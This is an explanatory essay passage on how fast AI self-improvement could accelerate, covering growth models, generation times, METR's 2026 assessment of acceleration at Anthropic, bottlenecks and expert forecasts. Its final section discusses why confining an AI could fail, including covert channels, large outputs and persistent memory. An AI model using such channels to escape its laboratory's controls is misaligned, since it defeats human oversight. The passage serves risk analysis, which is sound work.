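Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of uncertain historical estimates from three areas of AI research. With these values, doubling the research labour makes progress 2.64 times as fast, while doubling A makes further progress 2.01 times as hard. Doubling A therefore multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements alone have recently taken to double the efficiency of training.

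| Doubling | Length in months | Total months so far | A compared with the start | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 12.5 | 16 | 2.9 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 6th | 1.1 | 15.1 | 64 | 5.1 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 | 6.6 |
| 8th | 0.7 | 16.7 | 256 | 8.7 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 | 11.4 |

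After nine doublings, or about 17 months, A is 512 times its starting value and doubling more than ten times as fast as it did at the start. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Without acceleration, nine doublings would take about 40 months, and A would have risen only 14-fold after 17 months.

Most of the acceleration comes late. After a year, progress is less than three times as fast as at the start, and a laboratory might mistake this for an unusually productive year. The last four doublings then take a little over three months in total, compared with 18 months at the original pace.

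Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that A would become infinite after 19.0 months if the doublings kept getting shorter in this way. Chan and colleagues, like Solomonoff, interpret this as the point where the model breaks down. Some problems can't be solved until others have been, and hardware speed is limited.

The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. If λ were 1 and β about 0.72, r would be the same as in the example, but each doubling would take 82% as long as the last instead of 76%. Reaching ten times the original pace would take 12 doublings, or about 23 months.

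This matters because a λ of 1.40 is unusually high, meaning that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress. Ord notes that λ is at most 1 in Jones's model, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. Solomonoff argued for higher values in an afterthought to his essay. Human scientists exchange ideas slowly through speech, while the parts of one large machine could share everything they know in full detail. Copies of an AI model might fall somewhere between human scientists and the parts of a single machine.

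A high λ also makes the speed of takeoff very sensitive to how a developer uses its AI researchers. If the developer permanently assigned half of them to safety, then with λ at 1.40, every stage would take 2.64 times as long, and the 17 months would become about 45. Growth would still accelerate, because r would not change.

Even exact values of λ and β would not give an exact date. Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random times, more often as A rises. If each improvement raises A by 1%, A becomes infinite after 15.5 to 17.9 months in nine cases out of ten. If each one doubles A, the range widens to about 10 to 32 months. Random timing averages out over many small improvements, but good or bad luck with a few large ones could move the date by a year. Li and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the mathematics, not as forecasts.

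### When r is below 1

If β stayed at 1.01 but λ were only 0.81, r would be about 0.8. The first doubling would again take 4.5 months, but each later one would take 15% longer than the last. The ninth would take nearly 14 months, and all nine would take more than six years. A would still be rising by then, but its growth rate would have fallen to less than a third of its starting value.

Takeoff could still be fast with an r below 1. Chan and colleagues' example starts at today's pace of progress, as if the AI workforce at first did no more research than the human one it replaced. The calculation does not use their estimate that one developer could run an AI workforce of at least two million expert researchers. If full automation immediately multiplied effective research labour by ten, then with an r of 0.8 the first doubling would take only about three weeks. Each later doubling would take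 longer, but after 17 months A would still have risen about 2,000-fold, more than in the example with an r of 1.39 and no initial jump.

The equation probably exaggerates the effect of such a jump. With the original λ of 1.40, a tenfold jump in labour would make everything 25 times faster, and the infinity would arrive within about three weeks, which is less time than one large training run takes today. The equation also leaves out the computing power and data that the extra researchers would need. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked models of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year. The value of r is therefore useful for judging whether a burst of progress would sustain itself, but much less useful for estimating how large the first burst would be.

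### Generation time

The growth equation treats each small gain in A as if it took effect immediately. But a laboratory has to train, test and install a better model before it can do research. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound also grows in steps, because it needs time to travel back. If the microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, and a continuous curve describes the growth well. In AI development, each step can last months.

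If every generation takes the same amount of time, A cannot become infinite in a finite time. For example, if a generation takes three months, four fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A may be enormous at the end of the year but is still finite, however large the gains per generation. A can pass every finite level before a certain date only if infinitely many generations finish before that date.

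Ord turns this into a theorem. A grows to infinity in finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up to an infinite one. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations can finish by any given date, and since each gain is finite, A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, A can never grow by more than that total. If both conditions hold, infinitely many generations finish by a fixed date, and their gains make A infinite by then.

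The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. It does if each generation takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's story. It does not if the second generation takes ½ as long as the first, the third ⅓ as long as the first, the fourth ¼, and so on. In that case ⅓ + ¼ is more than ½, and so is the sum of the next four terms, and of the eight after them. The total grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite, even though the thousandth generation takes only a thousandth as long as the first.

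The size of the gains, by contrast, hardly affects whether A reaches infinity in finite time. If the generation times are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, A stays finite at every date, even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A, which makes A grow far faster than exponentially. If the generation times shrink slightly faster, with the nth generation taking 1/n^1.01, A can reach infinity even if the gains keep shrinking.

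Doubling times can mislead. If each generation takes three months but brings a larger gain than the last, the time A takes to double shrinks towards zero. From such figures, the standard equation would predict that A becomes infinite, but Ord's theorem rules this out.

The letter r can also cause confusion because Ord uses it for a different quantity. He writes the growth equation as dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β. In the 17-month example, his r is 1.39 and λ/β is 1.386, but they nearly agree only because β is close to 1. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, λ/β would be 1.4 and Ord's r would be 1.2. Ord's r and λ/β exceed 1 in exactly the same cases.

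### The 17 months with real training runs

In the worked example, the ninth doubling lasts about 15 days. According to Chan and colleagues, leading companies' training runs can currently take three months or more. If each generation takes three months, fewer than six fit into 17 months, and each has to roughly triple A to produce the same 512-fold rise. At today's pace, A grows by only about 60% in three months.

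The smooth curve also doubles four times in a little over its last three months. Each doubling relies on AI researchers that the previous one improved. If each generation of AI researchers took three months, the researchers in place at the start of that period would have to make the whole sixteenfold improvement themselves.

If we run the growth equation in three-month steps, keeping the AI researchers unchanged within each step and everything else as before, the nine doublings take about 27 months instead of 17. Growth still accelerates, since a constant pace would take 40 months, but the delay removes a good part of the speed-up.

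Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought studied the same obstacle with a spreadsheet model in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He found that the explosion would take about three times as long if the initial training run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasted 30. With 100-day runs, the explosion took more than ten months unless he chose very extreme parameter values. He tentatively concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it, though he described the work as a rough note.

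A fixed delay has a similar effect in a continuous model. Li and colleagues make research labour depend on the value of A some months earlier, and prove that any delay, however short, removes the infinity for every value of r. With a three-month delay and the r from the worked example, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which is still far faster than exponential growth. At that rate, a system that had improved tenfold would be 100 times better than at the start about six months later, and 10,000 times better about six months after that.

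Laboratories can shorten the loop by continuing to improve a model after its main training run, or by making training more efficient so that a given level of capability takes less time to reach. Ord points out that some loops are already very short, since an AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds. But such changes affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects their benefits to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. At the other extreme, developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

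Ord thinks the generation time will probably reach a minimum. If so, a takeoff might have three phases. Progress would accelerate while automation brought the generation time down from human to machine speed, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and level off as the possible improvements ran out. The growth equation could describe the accelerating phase well but fail once the generation time stopped falling.

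AI progress could still be dangerous without an explosion in the mathematical sense, where it goes to infinity. Ord gives the example of AI that speeds up research tenfold and then never accelerates it again. Society would face a decade's worth of progress every year.

### The recursive reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Above 1 the outbreak grows, and below 1 it dies out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar quantity for AI research, the recursive reproduction number:

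R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. Some of that benefit is lost when experiments fail, reviewers run out of time, or good ideas never make it into the next model, and χ (chi) is the fraction that survives. σ (sigma) measures how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1.

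Suppose a is 3 and σ is 2. If half of the potential benefit reaches the next system, R is 0.75 and the effect dies away. If the laboratory gets better at checking and adopting its AI's ideas, so that 80% of the benefit reaches the next system, R rises to 1.2. A laboratory could therefore start a self-amplifying process by reorganising how it reviews code, even if its models have not become more intelligent.

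If capability is measured as the logarithm of A, the growth equation is a special case of Burtsev's model. The benefit that reaches the next system, χa, equals λ, and σ equals β, so R equals r. Burtsev's model also includes the losses along the way and the delay before an improvement leads to better research.

The delay limits how fast the amplification can happen, but doesn't affect whether R exceeds 1. However much computing power and labour a laboratory adds, the effect of a small improvement cannot grow at a rate faster than ln R divided by the delay, where ln is the natural logarithm. With R at 1.386 and a delay of three months, the effect takes at least 6.4 months to double, which matches the figure from Li and colleagues' delayed equation. Halving the delay would halve this minimum. So once a laboratory has enough researchers, the main way to go faster is to shorten the loop, unless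 it can raise R.

Burtsev also distinguishes fast progress from self-amplifying progress. More money and computing power can speed up a laboratory whose R is below 1, and a laboratory whose R has just passed 1 may at first look no different from any other. In his simulations, he assumed a delay of half a year and, without feedback, 72 years between AI that matches humans broadly and superintelligence. Feedback too weak to bring R above 1 still cut this interval to 53 years, and the strongest feedback he tried cut it to less than six months. He chose these values to show the range of possible behaviour, so the dates are not forecasts.

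Amplification can also end by itself. As one approach to AI nears its limits, σ rises and R falls below 1 again, until a new idea opens up more room for improvement. The AI keeps the capabilities it gained during amplification, which may leave it far ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

Laboratories can also speed up one another's progress. Suppose two of them each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each gets a further 0.4 from the other's published results and tools. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they could, because their combined number is 1.1. A laboratory that measured only its own loop would wrongly conclude that progress was not accelerating.

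### What software quality leaves out

In these models everything depends on A, but nobody has a good way to measure it. Ideally, a measure would include both efficiency, meaning the same work with less computing, and new abilities, but Chan and colleagues call it frustratingly unclear how to weigh one against the other. Cunningham and colleagues define A by the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, which can at least be measured. By one such measure, training a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, took 700 times less computing power by 2026.

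That is a larger rise than the 512-fold one in the 17-month example, but a developer who used all of it to train another GPT-2 would only have a very cheap GPT-2. To get a more intelligent system, the developer has to spend the savings on training a stronger model, and the growth equation doesn't specify how much more intelligent that model would be. Ord therefore says such growth models show an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He suggests treating them as something of a lower bound, because a laboratory could also work at every stage on making its AI more intelligent.

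Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a millionfold rise in A might mean in practice. A laboratory might run 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and also significantly more capable. The extra copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000, so the remaining factor of 250 would have to come from the extra capability. In their illustration, each AI would then surpass the best human expert by about three times as much as the best expert surpasses a typical one. A millionfold rise in A would therefore not make each AI anything like a million times as intelligent.

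Other measures also have problems. Ord points out that a system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, which may only mean that the tasks were too easy. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat similarly, and could rise without limit while the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job.

A single number also leaves out uneven progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half of the computing power, even reducing the improvable part's use to zero would only double overall efficiency. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then stall, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

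They also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the wider world. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. An AI could become superb at speeding up training code, where a test soon shows whether a change works, but improve much less at biology, military strategy or persuasion, where feedback is slow and success is hard to define. In that case even a very sharp rise in A would not show how soon the system could cause a catastrophe.

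## Evidence for a fast or a slow takeoff

The speed of a takeoff would depend on facts that only AI companies can observe directly, such as how quickly their unreleased models improve and how much computing power they spend on experiments. Outsiders usually have to infer these from public benchmarks, staff surveys and historical data. But in the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records, and the result comes closer than any earlier work to measuring the feedback loop directly.

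### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a true speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. The assessment draws on eleven weeks of work inside the company by a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, headcount and the use of AI.

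The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
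| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval accounts for noise in the scores but assumes the method of analysis is right. The second row is therefore more worrying, since a pace of 1.1 times the old one would hardly be an acceleration. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The benchmarks are becoming too easy for the newest models, which makes further progress harder to measure.

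The shape of the trend is also open to dispute, because one unusually large model could raise the scores once without speeding up later progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit this account, with a jump at Mythos Preview and no change of pace. METR's graph also includes unreleased models, which don't fit a jump alone. But in *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the pace afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased models share their initial training with public ones, in which case they add little independent evidence. The difference matters for forecasts because a faster pace might continue by itself, while a second jump would need another unusually large model.

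Readers can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. This evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing it all might not have settled them either, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

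METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free in its data analysis. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also concedes that it could lose future access to companies by criticising the redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. On the other hand, the findings seem to have differed from what METR expected. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

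### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. Its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

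Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that AI accounts for less than half of that acceleration. He argues that much of it comes from the computing power researchers use to test ideas, as distinct from the computing power used to train the final model. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more computing power for testing. AI assistance and computing power for testing then increase together, so an analysis that ignores the computing power overestimates AI's contribution.

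Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth (on a logarithmic scale). Multiplying METR's 80% by that share gives about 44%. The correction is this large only if Anthropic expanded its experiments in proportion to the help it got from AI.

The cause matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy refers to it. The policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. AI must also be a plausible cause of the change, as opposed to extra computing power or other inputs. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has, but if Tadepalli is right, the second condition is harder to meet.

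Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it had plausibly passed 2 overall. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

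### From doubled progress to superintelligence

METR measured how fast benchmark scores rose. Inferring from this how much faster researchers now work, or when superintelligence will arrive, requires further assumptions.

Cotra reasons that a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how well the algorithms use that power. If growth in computing power did not speed up, better algorithms must have supplied all of the extra progress. If the two had previously contributed equally, the algorithmic part must have tripled for total progress to double. Allowing for doubt about AI's share, Cotra estimates an increase of two to three times.

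Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments grew no faster than before, then making progress two to three times faster required four to nine times as much effective labour, the square of the speed-up. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it requires still more labour. Cotra therefore estimates a perhaps tenfold increase in effective labour by November, as if Anthropic's researchers had ten days to work for every calendar day.

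Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve times, but such reports are weak evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, and METR's research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The squaring step is especially fragile. If Anthropic expanded its experiments in step with AI's help, as Tadepalli argues it had reason to, two to three times as much of each input would have been enough at the start. The same benchmark trend would imply far less than a tenfold speed-up, even allowing somewhat for ideas getting harder to find.

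Cotra also considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with faster research producing better AI, which speeds up research further. An extrapolation that Cotra calls naive gives superintelligence within a year. METR's main figure can't show whether the acceleration is compounding, because it compares the average pace of one period with that of another. A laboratory that doubled its pace in October 2025 and then held it constant would produce the same figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

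### Historical returns to research effort

Older data provide separate evidence on whether acceleration would last. Fully automated research speeds up if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1. While progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both measured on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency rises tenfold a year while effort triples, r is about 2.1.

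Even the first of these growth rates is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year in pretraining, the first stage of training. For the whole training process, they cite one estimate of a 3.5-fold yearly increase and another of a 10-fold increase.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data. Chan and colleagues report that the pair's central estimates for three subfields of AI research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. These estimates all favour acceleration, and Chan and colleagues conclude from them that diminishing returns alone would not prevent an intelligence explosion. But the data are limited, and in two of the three subfields the 90% interval extends below 1.

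Growing computing power may also have inflated the estimates of r. Researchers have had far more of it for experiments each year, and an estimate that counts only people as research effort attributes to them the progress that the extra chips made possible. Suppose efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles. Counting only researchers gives an r of about 1.6. But if experiments matter as much as researchers, and the computing power for them grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues report for the total stock of AI chips, then r is only about 1.2.

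### Four bottlenecks

In a software-driven explosion, the number of AI researchers could multiply within months while the number of chips hardly changed. If chips supply half of the research effort and stay fixed, the r of 1.2 in this example falls to about 0.6, and progress slows. Better software could compensate by letting the same chips run more experiments, but only if the experiments don't have to get bigger.

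Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this problem in 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. They might need it because a test on a small model may reveal little about what works in a very large one. One counterargument is that researchers can already predict some behaviour of large models from very small ones, and could learn to do it better.

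The available figures don't show which of these views is right. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for training that did not directly produce a public model. A laboratory therefore has a lot of computing power that it could use more efficiently, but it also seems to need many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic progress is 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. This suggests that some improvements work well only at large scale, which favours the pessimists. Whitfill and Wu tried to determine from changes in prices how easily labour could replace computing power, but got no clear answer.

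Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that, on present trends, the internet will not supply new data fast enough after 2028 to keep AI improving even at today's rate. People may struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are. Developers have reduced this problem in mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning. The method also suits AI research, because an agent can make a change, run the code and measure the result. A shortage of data might therefore leave AI able to keep improving itself but hold it back in fields where results come more slowly, such as biology.

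Some research tasks may resist automation. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research cannot run more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Removing this limit requires the human share to keep shrinking. In a mathematical study from July 2026, Tom Davidson and colleagues found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite such tasks. But nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult. At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

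Training runs are probably the most important of the steps that simply take time, because they determine how long each cycle takes in any self-improvement loop that needs a newly trained model. Developers can shorten the delay by improving existing models or training more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how much delay would remain. In Davidson's 2025 spreadsheet model, retraining slowed an intelligence explosion without stopping it, but the model is only a rough guide.

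### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Estimates of r concern a future in which AI does all the research. To judge the present, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress has reached self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of staff, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They rearrange their condition for this into a form they can estimate from data: the product of r, how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency must exceed 1. A laboratory with an r of 1.5 would therefore still fall short if better AI added little to its research effort, for instance because experiments were the bottleneck.

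Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

dprkay puts the recent trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year at the earlier pace. If Anthropic's version of the index uses the same scale, a year at the earlier pace would multiply research productivity by about 3.6 if each point adds 9%, or by about 8 if each point adds 15%.

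METR's finding of doubled progress is consistent with a loop below this threshold, because Anthropic can accelerate while it adds chips and staff even if progress would slow once it stopped adding them. The doubling therefore does not show that the company could keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips.

The 9% figure is rough because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which may be too generous. In April, when Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having them work four times as fast. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concluded in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength draws on the same model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures imply that it would have to be only about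 1.7 times stronger. These two readings of one model differ so widely that the 15% threshold cannot serve as a reliable warning sign.

There are also reasons to think the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the gain per point has been increasing, and Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are approaching the threshold. At least for Anthropic, METR's measurement went against Naam's further argument, made less than six weeks earlier, that there were no signs of acceleration.

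Revenue creates another feedback loop. A better model earns more money, which the company can spend on chips and data for the next model, so AI progress could accelerate even if the software loop was too weak to cause this alone. But new data centres and chip factories take years to build, so the revenue loop runs much more slowly than the software loop. Political and regulatory limits could slow it further.

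Better estimates would require figures that companies mostly keep private. The biggest gap is how much computing power they use to run AI as a researcher. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to this computing power.

### Science as a self-improving system

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, name the AI researcher François Chollet among the critics who think diminishing returns or more fundamental limits would prevent a sudden rise beyond human understanding. His best argument, from a 2017 essay, is a comparison with science, which already improves itself by producing the computers, instruments and methods that make later science more productive. Scientists and their tools have multiplied, he argued, but progress has stayed roughly steady because each solved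 problem leaves harder ones and new bottlenecks.

AI research itself has followed this pattern. From 2023 to 2025, the leading companies' total staff grew by a factor of two to three each year and the supply of chips grew even faster, while AI improved at a rapid but fairly steady pace. If that pace already requires resources to grow this quickly, a large workforce of automated researchers might do little more than sustain it.

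If the number of human researchers grows at a steady rate, the growth equation predicts steady progress whether r is above or below 1. The historical record therefore doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. The value of r would begin to matter once automation made the size of the workforce depend on progress.

Automation could also make the research workforce grow much faster. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI does all the research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would make the AI workforce a hundred times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. This growth could cause a burst of progress, even if diminishing returns later ended it.

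But this answer works only if the extra researchers have something useful to do. A hundred times as many AI researchers can't run a hundred times as many experiments on the same chips unless each experiment needs much less computing power. Chollet's argument therefore remains strongest on bottlenecks, though this is also the point on which there is the least evidence.

### What researchers expect

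Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were in academia, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed much more about what would happen afterwards, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

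Company researchers may know more, because they see unreleased systems and internal results. Their careers, and often their money, also depend on the success of AI, which could make them too confident. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

The 25 participants do not represent the whole field either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. People who take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to write or talk about it were therefore more likely to be included. The interviews also took place before most of the events and measurements of 2026.

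Those events have changed some people's minds. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's assessment as part of his evidence, so his forecast should not count as independent confirmation of it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who had earlier argued that prosaic AI could be dangerous, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nothing slows development.

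Two well-informed forecasters discussed the same evidence in late November and disagreed about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises the estimate of Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, as about 20%, though he said 10 to 20% in the conversation itself. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50%.

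Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over how far software alone can take AI. A software-driven intelligence explosion would have to improve AI by many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give such an explosion much credence. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, and AI's present weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly. Both accept that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that even the lower one calls for a serious plan.

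Expert opinion has shifted towards much earlier dates for human-level AI since Turchin and Denkenberger wrote. Researchers in the 2017 survey they relied on gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two participants in the 2026 debate, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation, though he was answering a somewhat different question. The survey result doesn't show how fast the researchers expected a takeoff to be, because it concerned when human-level AI would arrive.

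## Conditions under which confinement could fail

A laboratory's barriers have to hold against systems that keep improving throughout takeoff, whether it lasts months or decades. In the 1970s, computer scientists studied a simpler version of this problem, which was how to prevent an ordinary program from leaking secrets.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. For instance, a company that hires an accounting program might worry that the program's owner is collecting its figures. Wrong answers would be evidence that the program does the accounts badly, but the company would usually see no sign that the program was leaking the figures.

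Total isolation, in which a program keeps no memory between jobs and calls no other program, would solve the problem. Lampson considered this rule "quite impractical" because it would forbid even ordinary requests to the operating system, which can leak information. He therefore let a confined program call others if they were also confined or the customer trusted them not to leak. Nobody can confine the operating system itself, so the customer has to trust it.

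A program can still leak information through stored files, through legitimate channels such as the bill that its owner has to receive, and through covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. Lampson's remedy for the bill and the covert channels is to let the customer decide what goes into them. For example, the customer could work out the bill from a published price list. An easier remedy is to accept a small leak and limit its size. A standard form can cut the information hidden in a bill to a few bits or tens of bits. Lampson thought a trustworthy operating system was possible, but he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

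These remedies work for a bill because the customer knows roughly what it should contain. A laboratory that uses AI for research can't specify the output in advance, because it runs the AI to get code and ideas that its staff don't already have. It also can't limit the output to a few bits, because a code change of 1,000 lines at 40 characters per line takes about 320,000 bits, and a laboratory may want thousands of such changes.

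An AI that does research also needs code to modify, data to train on, computing power for experiments and readers who will act on the results. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's test environments as isolated virtual computers, some of them without internet access. Even these needed access to some internal services. Lampson's ban on memory is just as hard to keep, because agents that work for days need notes and files, and anything an AI contributes to training a successor remains after the job ends.

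### Why no program can test every AI for safety

If useful work requires an outlet, a laboratory might hope to check each program before running it and block those that would harm people. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no test can always determine correctly, for every program and every input, whether running the program on that input will harm people.

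The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm test would provide such a procedure.

1. Take any program T and any input I. T only calculates, so it can't harm anyone by itself.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
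3. The new program causes harm if T finishes, and never causes harm if T runs forever.
4. Apply the harm test to the new program. The answer also reveals whether T finishes.
5. This works for every T and every I, so the harm test would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so the harm test can't exist.

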